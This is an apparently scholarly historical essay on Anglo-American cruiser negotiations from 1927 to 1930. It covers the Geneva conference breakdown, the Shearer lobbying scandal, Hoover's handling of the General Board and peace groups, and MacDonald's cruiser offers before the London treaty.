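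The American navy's General Board wanted equality with Britain and as many heavy cruisers as it could get. It distrusted a six-inch limit on guns, and Britain had several dozen merchant ships that could carry such guns in wartime. Gibson first proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for Britain and the United States, a low figure because Congress would probably not pay for more. On 5 July Jones raised this to 400,000 tons and called it the Americans' "maximum effort" to meet the British view.

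Seventy cruisers would fit into 400,000 tons only if they averaged about 5,700 tons. If fifteen of them displaced 10,000 tons each, the other 55 would have to average about 4,500, but the British had proposed light cruisers of up to 7,500. Kellogg received estimates of Britain's requirement ranging from 462,000 to 596,000 tons. He told the British ambassador, Sir Esme Howard, that accepting such figures would make the administration a "laughing stock".

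Kellogg used peace opinion to explain why he could not accept a high total. Bridgeman argued similarly against large ships. The Spectator (1928) reported his defence that accepting 10,000 tons as the standard for cruisers would have meant going to a conference on limiting armaments and agreeing to increase them. Each government could therefore tell its public that the other was asking for more arms.

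### Taking the case to the public

The first leak came from French journalists, who revealed the large British tonnage figure. American reporters mostly favoured their own delegation, and William Shearer, a lobbyist secretly paid by shipbuilders, gave some of them technical tables. In early July Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told his delegates to use their own press contacts to explain British aims.

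Bridgeman then demanded an open session for 11 July because he thought newspapers had misrepresented the British case. Gibson and the Japanese delegate Ishii Kikujirō objected that positions would harden under public scrutiny, but won only a delay until the 14th. Bridgeman had meanwhile defended the seventy cruisers at a press conference, where sceptical reporters concluded that he was retreating from parity with the United States.

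Gibson and Ishii had a point. According to Fanning, some British ministers worried that Britain's public demand for seventy cruisers and about 600,000 tons would commit them to a building programme they had not approved. The Americans could more easily back away from their claim to 25 heavy cruisers, which Jones had made in a closed committee and Gibson had not reported to Kellogg. At the open session, Gibson denied that the delegation had meant to claim so many.

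Bargaining continued after the open session. Gibson had said there that the United States might accept terms on which Britain and Japan agreed, and within three days the two countries had agreed on some. Britain and the United States would each be allowed up to 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, including up to twelve heavy cruisers. Japan would be allowed up to 325,000 tons, including up to eight heavy cruisers. Each country could also keep some older ships beyond its total, which would help Britain reach the number of ships it wanted.

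Geneva resembles the case in which both leaders tie their hands and leave no treaty that both can accept. In the numerical example, however, the two countries could have agreed until their leaders spoke, whereas at Geneva the naval staffs' limits were already far apart. The General Board had advised the American delegates before the conference to accept no more than 400,000 tons, and the Admiralty had already ruled out any reduction in its 45 trade-protection cruisers. Publicity made these existing limits harder to abandon.

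The civilians were more willing to compromise than their advisers. In private, Cecil and Bridgeman were willing to accept a limit of 400,000 tons until 1931, but wanted at least 465,000 if the limit had to last until 1936. Gibson drafted a telegram suggesting 15 heavy cruisers instead of 25, but Jones and Admiral Frank Schofield persuaded him not to send it. Schofield told a colleague that the Americans could "quite well afford to break up the conference" if the alternative was to sacrifice national interests.

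### The divided cabinet

The cabinet in London was divided even before the terms with Japan arrived. Churchill, now chancellor of the exchequer, thought a breakdown would do little harm. He expected the Americans to build perhaps ten cruisers, and to build slowly if Britain did. Chamberlain feared a naval race and thought failure would spoil the chances of wider disarmament. Beatty considered the proposed tonnage too small for Britain's needs and rejected parity in every class of ship. He and Churchill persuaded their colleagues to call Bridgeman and Cecil home.

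Bridgeman protested that the naval team at Geneva, including Vice-Admiral Frederick Field, had accepted the scheme. But after a bitter debate, ministers insisted that new light cruisers should carry no guns larger than six inches. They also decided to publicize the British position. On 27 July Chamberlain told the Commons that he trusted the conference would succeed (Hansard, 1927). But the government's statement added that any temporary equality with the United States must not become "an immutable principle".

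The Spectator (1927) found the ministers' statements encouraging, but the American delegates were discouraged and replied that they would never limit one class of cruiser without the other. Ministers could have changed a private instruction without much embarrassment, but they had now announced their reservation in both houses of Parliament.

Coolidge was no more flexible. He was spending the summer in South Dakota, and in early July he had telegraphed, "Let blame fall where may." When he saw the Anglo-Japanese terms, he wrote that the Americans could be content to have made a fair offer and leave others responsible for rejecting it. He seems to have expected to escape blame for the failure, so he had little reason to accept an awkward compromise. By 30 July officials in both capitals were working on their closing statements, and Kellogg had the final session moved from 1 to 4 August to give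 himself more time.

The delay allowed one last attempt at an agreement. Allen Dulles, the American legal adviser, suggested a clause that would let any country that felt threatened by another's shipbuilding call a new conference and, if that failed, leave the treaty on a year's notice. Cecil wanted the clause to apply whenever a country decided to build cruisers with guns larger than six inches. He threatened to resign if the cabinet would not make concessions, and several ministers on Churchill's side threatened to resign if it did. The cabinet rejected the clause on 3 August, and the conference ended the next day.

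### Cecil's resignation

Cecil resigned a few days later. Sir Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, called his resignation letter a "poisonous document". When Cecil wrote a slightly milder version, Hankey and Balfour advised Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin not to let him publish it, because it would mislead people abroad about British policy. The letter published in the newspapers on 30 August left out the details of the quarrel.

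*Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* (1994) notes that the government was very concerned about bad publicity at home and especially in the United States. A Foreign Office official wrote a memorandum on how Cecil's resignation would affect American opinion. The concern was reasonable because Cecil had been in the cabinet and could confirm what American delegates had been saying about British policy.

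On 16 November Cecil gave his account to the House of Lords. According to *House of Lords*, a cable printed in New Zealand, he had gone to Geneva expecting his instructions to cause serious difficulty. He said he was repeatedly forced to defend positions that seemed indefensible, which made Britain look lukewarm about disarmament. He also attacked Churchill for publicly rejecting "mathematical parity" with the United States soon after the conference, saying that this "bangs, bolts and bars the doors" against an agreement.

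Ramsay MacDonald, the leader of the Labour opposition, praised Cecil's speech when he moved a Commons motion blaming the government. According to Hansard, he complained that Chamberlain had forgotten "to scout the field before he joined his battle" and that a delegation of naval experts had no business conducting a political negotiation.

### Why the conference failed

MacDonald was right about the lack of preparation, but more conversations might not have helped. Jones and Beatty had talked in 1926, and the Americans came away with a false idea of British policy. Careful talks between governments might have exposed the disagreement early enough for Coolidge to postpone the conference, but an agreement would still have required one side to give way.

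Naval officers had too much influence, and the opening proposals of all three countries followed their admirals' recommendations. Hall thinks that strong civilian delegates could have overcome this if their heads of government had fully supported them. But the conflict was not simply between admirals and politicians, since Admiral Field accepted the compromise with Japan while two civilians, Churchill and Coolidge, opposed concessions.

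Britain wanted many ships and the Americans wanted large ones. This strategic difference was less urgent than it seemed, because the United States had not yet launched a single heavy cruiser under the Washington rules. The Spectator (1927) blamed the American delegation slightly more than the British, but criticized the British cabinet for letting the talks fail over the danger of inferiority. Everyone said that the United States was not a possible enemy, and it could outbuild Britain whenever it chose.

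The case for blaming publicity is weaker. Hall thinks it is impossible to assess how press reports affected the breakdown, and that closed meetings and uninformative bulletins encouraged rumours. The most promising terms emerged just after an open session, and the cabinet turned against them in private. Publicity did more damage before the conference, when the British did not show the Americans their plans because Beatty hoped for a public triumph, and again on 27 July, when ministers announced their reservation about parity.

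Fanning explains the failure mainly by the attitudes of the heads of government. Harding had needed a treaty to strengthen his position, but Coolidge was already popular, the economy was booming, and he wanted an agreement only if it came easily. Baldwin thought that failure would not harm his government. Many people wanted a treaty in 1927, but peace opinion put little pressure on either leader because neither expected to suffer much politically for failing to get one.

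### Resentment in Congress and Chamberlain's case for quiet diplomacy

After Geneva the Coolidge administration asked Congress for 71 ships costing $725 million. Peace groups flooded Washington with letters and telegrams, and after eight weeks the chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee withdrew the bill. A smaller bill for fifteen heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier passed the House in March 1928. Charles Abernathy of North Carolina told the House that he would have voted against new ships before the conference failed. In July The Spectator (1928) expected the big-navy programme to pass into a "trance if not death", but the Senate approved the smaller bill in February 1929.

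The British government had meanwhile slowed its own building, partly hoping that the Americans would follow. Bridgeman put off two cruisers in the autumn of 1927. When members of Parliament asked him in December to reconsider because of Coolidge's plans, he answered that he saw no grounds for doing so in the president's statement (Hansard, 1927).

Any goodwill this earned disappeared in the summer of 1928, when Chamberlain made a private bargain with France. The two governments agreed to limit heavy cruisers but not those with guns of six inches or less, which was close to what the Americans had refused at Geneva. In return Britain dropped its objection to France's large trained army reserves, but did not mention this concession in its official notice to Washington. Hearst obtained a French diplomatic letter about the deal and published it in September. Resentment over the bargain helped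 the cruiser bill pass the Senate.

In February 1929 Chamberlain admitted to Howard that he had had no policy towards the United States since the breakdown at Geneva. He had come to believe that the underlying quarrel was over Britain's claim to stop neutral ships in wartime. *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* quotes his telegram of 16 February, in which he urged great reserve and argued that less public discussion of such questions would improve the chance of agreement. Fanning doubts Chamberlain's explanation of the quarrel, since an American official had told the British that the trouble at Geneva was parity, not neutral shipping.

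Chamberlain's argument for discretion was sounder, although his own secret bargain had angered the Americans at least as much as any open session, because he had made it without them. He now let Washington know that he would welcome private naval talks between the two governments before any wider meeting. By the time he lost office in the spring of 1929, Baldwin had also decided that such talks must come before another conference.

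## Hoover against the big-navy lobby, 1929–30

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, a few weeks after Congress authorized fifteen heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier. The act allowed five cruisers a year over three years and, like earlier naval bills, asked the president to seek another conference. Hoover could therefore claim the authority of Congress whether he built ships or negotiated.

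Hoover, a Quaker and an engineer who had worked for years in China and London, preferred to negotiate. Fanning says that he disliked military men and military solutions, and that he had already spoken to the British in favour of disarmament in 1927, as secretary of commerce. Soon after the inauguration, Coolidge told him that he doubted "much headway" was possible on parity, but Hoover went ahead. In September 1929 he complained, in a letter meant for Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald, that Britain and the United States were building ships "at fabulous expense" while hoping to sink many of them within six years.

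Hoover's main obstacles were at home. The admirals of the General Board wanted heavy cruisers, the Navy League and its allies had just won a vote to build them, and a third of the Senate could block any treaty that gave them up.

### The yardstick

Hoover first sought a new way to compare fleets. At Geneva in 1927, the British had wanted many small cruisers and the Americans fewer large ones, so equal tonnage would not have meant equal strength. In the spring of 1929, Hoover and Hugh Gibson, the ambassador who had led the American delegation at Geneva, met at the White House and worked out a proposal for a formula, soon known as the yardstick. It would count a ton of one kind of ship as worth more or less than a ton of another, so that two fleets of different tonnage could count as equal.

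Gibson announced the idea on 22 April to the League of Nations commission preparing a general disarmament conference. In his speech, printed with Hoover's *The President's News Conference* (1929) of the following day, he said that a formula might include a ship's age, displacement and gun calibre. He also proposed "scrapping the term 'limitation'", because governments had used it for agreements that let fleets grow. The United States, he said, would accept any reduction, however drastic, that covered every type of warship. He based the appeal on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments had renounced war as an instrument of policy. Hoover told reporters, on condition that they did not quote him, that the Americans were looking for a "new base for discussion" and had not given up parity.

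Lord Cushendun, the British delegate, had learned of the speech in advance and welcomed it at once. Two days later Joseph Kenworthy, who had cited Borah's resolution in the Commons in 1921, asked how the government would respond, and Austen Chamberlain called the speech an "important statement", according to Hansard (1929).

Gibson told Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office that the formula was "ready in the President's safe". Hall finds no justification for this claim, though Hoover had been thinking about the problem. Time similarly told American readers that Hoover had personally devised an algebraic method for comparing fleets, and reported in May that the commission had adjourned without Britain or Japan asking to see it.

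Hoover raised expectations further on 30 May. In his *Memorial Day Address at Arlington National Cemetery* (1929), he called for a "rational yardstick" and said that to call it impossible was "the counsel of despair". He also attacked the big-navy lobby's methods without naming it, arguing that democracies would pay for growing navies only under a "continued appeal to fear". According to Time, the speech sharply raised hopes of disarmament. The Nation's *Editorials* (1929) found the speech highly encouraging but complained of "weasel words", especially Hoover's claim that armaments were only for defence.

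The next day, Navy Secretary Charles Adams asked the General Board for the first time how such a yardstick might work. By then Gibson had been advertising it for more than five weeks. The Board replied in June that nobody was likely to find a formula that measured fighting value, or to get other countries to agree on one. If the government insisted on a formula, the Board advised using only age and displacement. Hoover then turned privately to Admiral Hilary Jones, who sent him a long memorandum on the navy's shortage of modern cruisers and overseas bases. In July Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, devised his own scheme, in which the value of a ton differed by a fixed 10 per cent between destroyers, light cruisers and heavy cruisers. The Board rejected that too, objecting that destroyers and cruisers did different jobs and that recognizing two classes of cruiser might force the navy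 to build the smaller one.

Gibson had meanwhile told Craigie that Hoover had returned the yardstick to the Navy Department for "certain repairs and modifications". By 27 June he was suggesting that each country state its minimum needs, after which the formula could be "made to fit in with the result". Hall reasonably concludes that the yardstick had become a public relations exercise, used to justify a settlement rather than to reach one. In August Stimson proposed that an American cruiser fleet of 300,000 tons, with 23 heavy cruisers, count as equal to a British fleet of 330,000 tons. MacDonald asked to see the calculation, but there was no agreed formula to show him.

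Hoover and Stimson backed away from the yardstick partly because they had no formula. Fanning writes that they also feared a technical discussion would push other countries into separate talks and draw public attention to a mass of changing details. A formula would have given retired admirals a set of weightings to dispute, whereas parity was simpler and most Americans already expected it. Hoover had used the promise of a formula to revive public interest in naval talks, but publishing one might have helped his opponents.

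### Shearer's work and his lawsuit

Hoover found a more useful subject for publicity in William B. Shearer. *Time*'s "Army & Navy" column described Shearer as a self-styled naval expert and the inventor of a one-man torpedo. In December 1926 Bethlehem Shipbuilding and other companies hired him for $7,500 to promote the American merchant marine. The following spring they agreed to pay him $25,000 to attend the Geneva conference. Eugene Grace, the president of Bethlehem Steel, later said that the official who made the arrangement had wanted only an observer. Shearer spent six weeks in Geneva supplying reporters with statistics and attacking the British case. According to *Time*, he took the credit when the talks failed.

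Gibson reported big-navy propaganda at Geneva to the State Department in July 1927, and in December the department learned that a Bethlehem employee was responsible. Kellogg, then secretary of state, obtained an apology from the company's chairman. Shearer later testified that Kellogg had "hauled the Bethlehem Company on the carpet" and threatened it with the Department of Justice, according to *Navy Propaganda Inquiry*, a newspaper report on Papers Past. Grace said that he and his chairman had been shocked to discover who Shearer was and had dismissed him. Neither the company nor the government told the public.

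Shearer kept lobbying while Congress debated the cruiser bill, handing out yellow pamphlets that reused his Geneva material. Few members knew where the material came from. In March 1929 he wrote to the president of the Newport News shipyard that a secret British document he held had influenced the bill's progress. Papers Past's *American Shipbuilders* reports that Senate investigators later put the letter on record.

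According to Fanning, the companies had paid him over $6,000 in "hush money" in late 1928. In August 1929 he nevertheless sued Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri in New York, acknowledging that he had received $51,230 for services since 1926 and demanding another $257,655. To justify such a large sum, he had to describe his influence in the strongest terms, and in doing so revealed who had employed him.

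### The "useful public example"

On 30 August Hoover asked Stimson to look into Shearer's career. He wrote that the case might be a "useful public example" and that he expected to need one before they were done. He did not suggest in the note that Shearer had changed the outcome at Geneva.

A week later Hoover made the matter public. In his *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929) he said he could not believe the directors of the shipbuilding companies had been party to the arrangement as Shearer described it, but that the public was owed an explanation. He had asked the attorney general what action the government could take. He said every American had a right to "open propaganda", but objected to companies with a financial interest in warships secretly paying someone to influence opinion. This distinction let him avoid attacking the Navy League or naval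 officers for stating their views. But he also said the propaganda had opposed his negotiations over the past three months, which connected the lobby's current campaign with a scandal.

The companies denied Shearer's claims for payment. On 10 September the White House released Grace's letter, and Hoover declared in his *Statement on the Evidence of Propaganda in International Naval Negotiations* (1929) that investigators must go "to the very bottom" of the affair. When James McClintic, a member of the House naval committee, suggested that Admiral Jones had ties to Shearer, Hoover replied in a published letter (1929) that the two men had never met and that Jones deserved "the highest appreciation" for his public service. Hoover treated Jones fairly, even though Jones opposed much of what he wanted. This was also sensible, since a president who seemed to be smearing admirals might have lost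 the Senate's support.

Hall writes that Hoover saw the scandal as a way to forestall congressional and navy opposition to a treaty. Sir Robert Vansittart, MacDonald's private secretary, was in Washington at the time and reported that Hoover wished Britain could also find Shearer. The Spectator's *Naval Reduction* (1929) predicted that the president's denunciation would give the movement for smaller navies great momentum, unless he had badly miscalculated.

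### What the Senate inquiry heard

Senator Borah, who had begun the campaign for the Washington conference, now proposed a Senate investigation. The Senate gave its Naval Affairs Committee $10,000 for it, according to *Time*. Samuel Shortridge of California led a subcommittee with Henry Allen of Kansas and Joseph Robinson of Arkansas. The committee's printed record, *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930), covers hearings from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930.

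The shipbuilders tried to play down Shearer's role. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Big Navy Propaganda* (1929), one witness testified that the companies had never authorized Shearer to intervene in the cruiser dispute and that they now employed another man in Washington to run errands and collect facts. Shearer himself claimed less under oath than he had in his lawsuit. Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist* reports that he testified that no member of the American delegation had wanted the conference to fail, and that he did not claim to have broken it up.

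Both sides had reasons to distort the truth, but other evidence also suggests that Shearer had little influence on the negotiations. A State Department investigation found that he had barely affected the American delegates and their technical advisers. The shipbuilders' records showed that they had paid him as a lobbyist and got little in return. The General Board had settled on its cruiser demands before the conference, and the British cabinet rejected the last compromise for its own reasons. Shearer probably had more effect on newspapers. The *New York Times* obtained handouts he distributed at Geneva, including problems worked out at the Naval War College, and Hall notes that American reporters had relied heavily on such material.

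The White House also looked for a wider conspiracy. It asked Herbert Bayard Swope, editor of the *New York World*, to question officials of the National Security League, a patriotic society for which Shearer had made radio broadcasts against a naval agreement. Neither Swope nor federal investigators found strong ties between Shearer and the League's founder.

The scandal hurt the lobby anyway. The National Security League had gained members when Hoover began calling for disarmament, but lost them after the investigation. Fanning judges that the affair did much to turn editors and congressmen against arms builders and big-navy campaigners. Shearer hired Carnegie Hall in New York to give his own account of Geneva and drew 350 people, half of them with free tickets. The Navy League's pamphlets on parity and trade made little impression that winter. Joseph Cotton, the under-secretary of state,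 told British observers that navy supporters were much less "potent" than a year or two before.

Hoover had thus made good political use of a man who had done little to wreck the earlier conference. The payments were real, and the public had good reason to object to their secrecy. But the government had known about them for almost two years, and Hoover chose to publicize the case when it could help him most.

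### Overruling the General Board

The day after his second statement on Shearer, Hoover summoned the General Board to the White House, the only time he did so as president. The Board's formal position was weak. A navy secretary had created it by departmental order in 1900, without legislation or executive powers (Price 1989, *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*). But senators listened to its members, and if Hoover ignored them, his critics would have an argument against any treaty.

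The Board had just considered the latest British figures and asked for 339,000 tons of American cruisers: 21 new heavy ships, the ten existing *Omaha*-class light cruisers, and eight new light ones. Hoover angrily told the admirals to apply a yardstick and produce a lower total. They reluctantly estimated that allowing for age and displacement might reduce the eight new light cruisers to five, and conceded that counting gun calibre might reduce them to four. Hoover closed the meeting and had Stimson draft a telegram to London offering four. The admirals saw the draft and protested that they had calculated the reductions without agreeing to the yardstick. After a second meeting with Stimson, they agreed to five new light cruisers, which brought the total to 315,000 tons.

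The yardstick, which Hoover could not safely show the public, therefore helped him somewhat against his own advisers. Hall gives the Board more credit than Hoover did, because the Board had accepted a higher British figure than before and agreed to build some of the smaller cruisers it disliked. No document shows that the Shearer publicity made the admirals more willing to compromise. Hoover also had to answer the British that week, because MacDonald was waiting to announce his visit to America.

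Two days later Hoover gave reporters a long briefing that they could use only on their own authority. He insisted it was "not propaganda", according to the transcript of his news conference (1929). He told them the remaining dispute with Britain concerned only 30,000 tons, in navies of about 1,200,000 tons each, and whether the Americans would fill that tonnage with three heavy cruisers or with four or five light ones. He hoped that by 1936 a "better developed public opinion" would allow larger cuts. Reporters who followed this guidance would present the admirals' main objection as a small matter.

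Hoover had also answered the lobby directly that summer. In July he slowed work on three cruisers to match a British gesture. Paul McNutt, head of the American Legion, the main veterans' organization, telegraphed that the country could regain parity only if it kept building or Britain scrapped ships. Hoover replied publicly that the Legion's policy would be expensive and spread suspicion among the naval powers.

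### Choosing an admiral and two senators

Hoover chose Admiral William Pratt as chief technical adviser for the London conference, which opened in January 1930. Pratt commanded the United States Fleet, and many fellow officers had distrusted him since he helped Hughes prepare the Washington plan. He thought that war with Britain would never happen and that eighteen heavy cruisers were enough if the navy also got good light ones. Admiral Schofield, who had served on the Geneva delegation, estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of naval officers disagreed with Pratt. The Board responded by having Jones recalled from retirement and persuading Hoover to send him to London too.

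The technical argument was partly a misunderstanding, because the Board compared the eight-inch gun with the six-inch gun on the old *Omaha* cruisers, while Pratt had in mind a new six-inch gun that fired faster. With experts on both sides, Hoover and his delegates could choose eighteen heavy cruisers without appearing to reject all naval advice. Jones, who was suffering from ulcers, filed a minority report and sailed home.

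Hoover followed Harding's example by putting senators from both parties on the delegation. He chose David Reed of Pennsylvania, a Republican, and Robinson of Arkansas, a Democrat who had sat on the Shearer subcommittee and belonged to both the Naval Affairs and Foreign Relations committees. Stimson led the delegation, which also included Adams, Gibson and two other ambassadors.

### Restraining the peace groups

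Hoover's calls for reduction had encouraged people who wanted more than the delegation could deliver. In his 1929 Armistice Day speech he had again promised reduction and not just limitation. In February 1930 Frederick Libby, Carrie Chapman Catt and other campaigners started a petition, eventually signed by 1,200 people, against the American demands for a new battleship and more cruiser tonnage. Dorothy Detzer, the executive secretary of the American branch of the Women's International League, arranged daily letters to the president, and a State Department official complained that he had to commandeer typists to answer them.

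Cotton worried that the department had already lost the navy's supporters and was now losing the peace groups. With Hoover's approval, he suggested that the delegates take the lead in proposing reductions. Stimson answered that such a call from the president would make Hoover seem to side with the delegation's critics. In March, Stimson replied publicly to the petitions, some of them from Harvard. In a statement printed in the Harvard Crimson, he tried to correct the "impression" that his delegation's work would lead to larger navies.

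The peace groups also wanted the United States to promise to consult other governments if peace was threatened, hoping this would persuade France to sign. Hoover feared that Americans would see the promise as a military commitment and that the navy's supporters in the Senate would use it to defeat the whole treaty. Before breakfast on 25 March he telephoned Thomas Lamont, a partner in the Morgan bank, and asked him to stop the Foreign Policy Association from campaigning for such a promise. Lamont told its leaders to "hold their horses", and they agreed to do nothing more without consulting the White House. In London, Stimson restricted the press room to daily journalists, which shut out several peace organizations that had been using it.

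### The Senate in the summer of 1930

The treaty let the Americans build more cruisers than they had, so it disappointed people who had taken Hoover's promise of reduction literally. It also angered the Board by capping heavy cruisers at eighteen. Reed advised Hoover to wait until autumn and win over doubtful senators in private. James Watson, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted a vote at once, and Hoover agreed with him. Fanning suggests that Hoover may also have hoped an early vote would distract attention from rising unemployment and his veto of benefits for veterans of the Spanish-American War.

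In 1922 the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the Washington naval treaty without hearing from any admirals. This time both the Foreign Relations and Naval Affairs committees held hearings, and every member of the General Board testified against Pratt's position. Admiral Henry Wiley said that too many conferences would force the navy to "go out of business". Senator Hiram Johnson of California dismissed the claim that the treaty would promote peace as the "veriest twaddle" and called witnesses he knew opposed the treaty.

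Captain Harry Yarnell, one of the administration's naval witnesses, supported Pratt and stressed the treaty's political value. By questioning other officers, Reed established that nobody had proved the eight-inch gun's advantage beyond 20,000 yards, because gunners could hardly see where their shells fell at that range. Stimson argued that a fixed limit ended rivalry and that the resulting confidence would make later reductions possible. He was now defending "limitation", a word Gibson had proposed to scrap a year earlier. In a radio speech on 12 June, Stimson called the treaty's opponents "warriors" who were blind to half of the horizon.

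Public support was broad but lukewarm. The Daughters of the American Revolution and the *Chicago Tribune* opposed the treaty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported it because it saved money without endangering defence, and most newspapers moderately approved of it. Only four members of the Foreign Relations Committee voted against it. When the Senate adjourned in early July without acting, Hoover called a special session. The Senate consented to the treaty on 21 July by 58 votes to 9, thirteen more than the two-thirds required. It attached a reservation that there were no secret agreements.

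### Fanning's verdict, and Hoover's part

Fanning credits American peace groups with keeping disarmament in the news, turning fear of another war into support for negotiation, and lobbying officials to pursue talks. They were more energetic and independent than their British and Japanese counterparts. But he finds that they had little to do with the proposals in 1929 and could not sway decisions once the London conference began. Few campaigners understood the technical questions, and many underestimated nationalism and the need for private diplomacy. They came closest to changing policy on the consultative pact, while officials were divided, but lost their influence once officials united. Fanning thinks memories of the war and the desire to save money mattered more than organized pressure.

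This agrees with Knopf's finding that movements influence the decision to negotiate more than the terms, but it fits less well with his finding that they become important again at ratification. In 1930 the treaty disappointed many campaigners, and Hoover relied on senators, sympathetic officers and business support as well as on the general wish for peace.

The order of events suggests that Hoover was mostly mobilizing opinion. He had favoured disarmament since at least 1927, he and Gibson raised public hopes in the spring of 1929, and he wrote down his plan for using Shearer before he expressed any public outrage. When campaigners asked for more than he could get through the Senate, he had them quietened. He did not necessarily want less disarmament than they did privately, since he suggested to MacDonald that both countries abolish battleships after 1936.

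Hoover also paid close attention to what the public would accept. He had his staff survey editorials on the cruiser question, insisted on parity because Americans expected it, and rejected the consultative pact largely because he feared the reaction at home. He could use the Shearer case so effectively only because many people already suspected that arms makers profited from bad relations between countries. He roused opinion most actively over the lobby's methods, an issue on which the public was unlikely to demand more than he wanted.

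Hoover tried the approach again in October 1931, after Navy League president William Gardiner published a pamphlet warning that Hoover's policies would reduce the country to a third-rate naval power. In his *Statement Announcing a Committee of Inquiry Into Misstatements* (1931), Hoover accused Gardiner of an "indirect campaign of misinformation". Unlike Shearer, Gardiner had published his attack openly and under his own name.

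## MacDonald's appeals to opinion, 1929–30

Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in June 1929. Labour was the largest party in the House of Commons but had no majority, so the Conservatives and Liberals could vote the government out if they combined. MacDonald had more freedom in foreign policy than at home. Hall notes that Labour had promised in its election manifesto to promote disarmament and improve relations with the United States. MacDonald made Arthur Henderson foreign secretary but kept the naval talks with the Americans for himself.

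MacDonald could not easily defy the Admiralty. If the admirals complained in public that he was endangering the country's food supplies, the Conservatives would have a popular reason to bring him down. Charles Dawes, a former vice-president who arrived that month as American ambassador, told Stimson that MacDonald could not risk antagonizing the Admiralty and the opposition at the same time.

MacDonald was also less sure about parity than his public speeches suggested. In a letter to the American socialist leader Norman Thomas earlier that year, quoted by Fanning, he said he would let the Americans pack the Atlantic with ships "from New York to Southampton" and do nothing to restore parity. Yet in the same letter he blamed the United States as much as Britain for the failure at Geneva, and argued that only Britain had been facing "geographical and industrial reality".

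### The journalist and the invitation

The idea of a visit to Washington reached MacDonald through the newspapers as much as through diplomats. In January 1929, before his inauguration, Hoover discussed an unofficial mission to London with Edward Price Bell, the longtime London correspondent of the *Chicago Daily News*. Hoover wanted to win British newspapers over to reconciliation and find out whether Baldwin would meet him. Bell reached London in April and soon had the support of *The Observer*, whose editor, J. L. Garvin, was a friend.

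Bell expected the Conservatives to win the election and had not approached any Labour leaders. After Labour won, he showed some of Hoover's letters to Lord Thomson, a friend of MacDonald, who told him that MacDonald should accept an invitation within twenty-four hours. On 9 June Garvin announced in *The Observer* that the new prime minister would be glad to go, and other newspapers in both countries took up the story.

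Dawes disliked the plan. King George V recorded in his diary that the ambassador expected Americans hostile to Britain to complain that their country, "as usual, would give way to England". On 16 June Dawes persuaded MacDonald to wait until the naval talks had made progress. On the evening of 18 June both men gave speeches that they had told reporters would begin the negotiations. Dawes told nearly five hundred guests at a London dinner that statesmen must not let naval experts overawe them. MacDonald spoke to the town council of Lossiemouth, in Scotland, about "security by disarmament". Neither mentioned an invitation. Newspapers began to speculate that there would be no visit, and on 20 June MacDonald had his private secretary, Vansittart, announce that the prime minister would go "at the first opportunity".

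Hall finds it remarkable how far MacDonald followed public opinion and Bell's lobbying while disregarding the diplomats. But Hoover had helped to create the expectation to which MacDonald was responding. Even the American embassy did not know of Hoover's part in this. On 10 July, the day after Bell had lunched with Hoover at the White House, a senior embassy official complained to Washington about an "American newspaperman" who had persuaded MacDonald that he carried a semi-official invitation.

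### From seventy cruisers to fifty

The British had asked for seventy cruisers at Geneva, but according to Fanning, the Admiralty lowered the figure to sixty shortly after Labour's victory. It had its own reasons to be more flexible. The Treasury wanted cheaper ships, efforts to develop a good eight-inch gun had failed, and naval planners thought they could buy more six-inch cruisers for the same money. Dawes also reported in June that MacDonald meant to make the Admiralty more cooperative, according to a note in *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932*.

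MacDonald's first gesture was to suspend work on two cruisers. He told Dawes of the plan on 11 July, which gave Hoover time to prepare a matching announcement, and made the decision public on the 24th. Rumours spread that he had stopped the cruiser *Exeter* as well. On 30 July the Admiralty denied this and explained that the two suspended ships belonged to the 1928 programme, according to the newspaper cable *Naval Disarmament*.

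The figures were harder to settle. At the end of July MacDonald proposed 60 cruisers for Britain, 15 of them heavy, and 18 heavy cruisers for the United States. Stimson replied through Dawes that Britain had only 52 cruisers in service, so the proposal would be an increase. MacDonald answered that a navy's strength included the ships that "must be built", and that reduction had to allow for them. Labour had promised voters disarmament, and they probably would not have understood reduction to mean cutting ships that had not yet been built.

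According to the newspaper report *Formula Found*, Senator Borah said in early August that Britain should sink ships until it reached the American level, as the United States had offered to do in 1921. He argued that if the Americans had to build up to the British level, parity would cost taxpayers more and become "a menace". Hoover would need Borah's support for any treaty.

On 8 August MacDonald lowered Britain's demand to 50 cruisers. He had calculated that Britain would have 49 left in 1936 if it replaced none of its ageing cruisers, so he offered to build only enough new ships to keep the dockyards employed and prevent too many cruisers from growing old at once. The new total was 20 lower than Britain's demand at Geneva, but it would reduce the fleet by only two. Stimson was still delighted, because the two governments now had a basis for agreement.

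Britain and the United States still disagreed about heavy cruisers. The Americans wanted 23, against 15 for Britain. MacDonald insisted that he was worried about Japan, which was seeking 70 per cent of the American figure. That would entitle it to 16 heavy cruisers, one more than Britain. If the Americans stopped at 18, Japan could claim no more than 13. The table below shows the main offers. The figures for 1929 come from Hall, and the last row is from the treaty.

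| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 1929 | 60 cruisers, 15 heavy | 23 heavy under the existing programme |
| 8–15 August | 50 cruisers, 15 heavy, about 330,000 tons | 23 heavy, 300,000 tons in all |
| 30 August–11 September | 50 cruisers, 15 heavy, 339,000 tons | 21 heavy, 315,000 tons in all |
| 6 October, in private | No change | Hoover hints at 18 heavy and 17 light |
| Treaty, April 1930 | 15 heavy, 339,000 tons | 18 heavy, 323,500 tons in all |

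The British total rose at the end of August because MacDonald wanted fourteen new ships by 1936 instead of the seven the Americans thought he had offered. Stimson protested that he would have to "reconsider the entire situation", then gave way when MacDonald assured him that the figures "really touch bottom".

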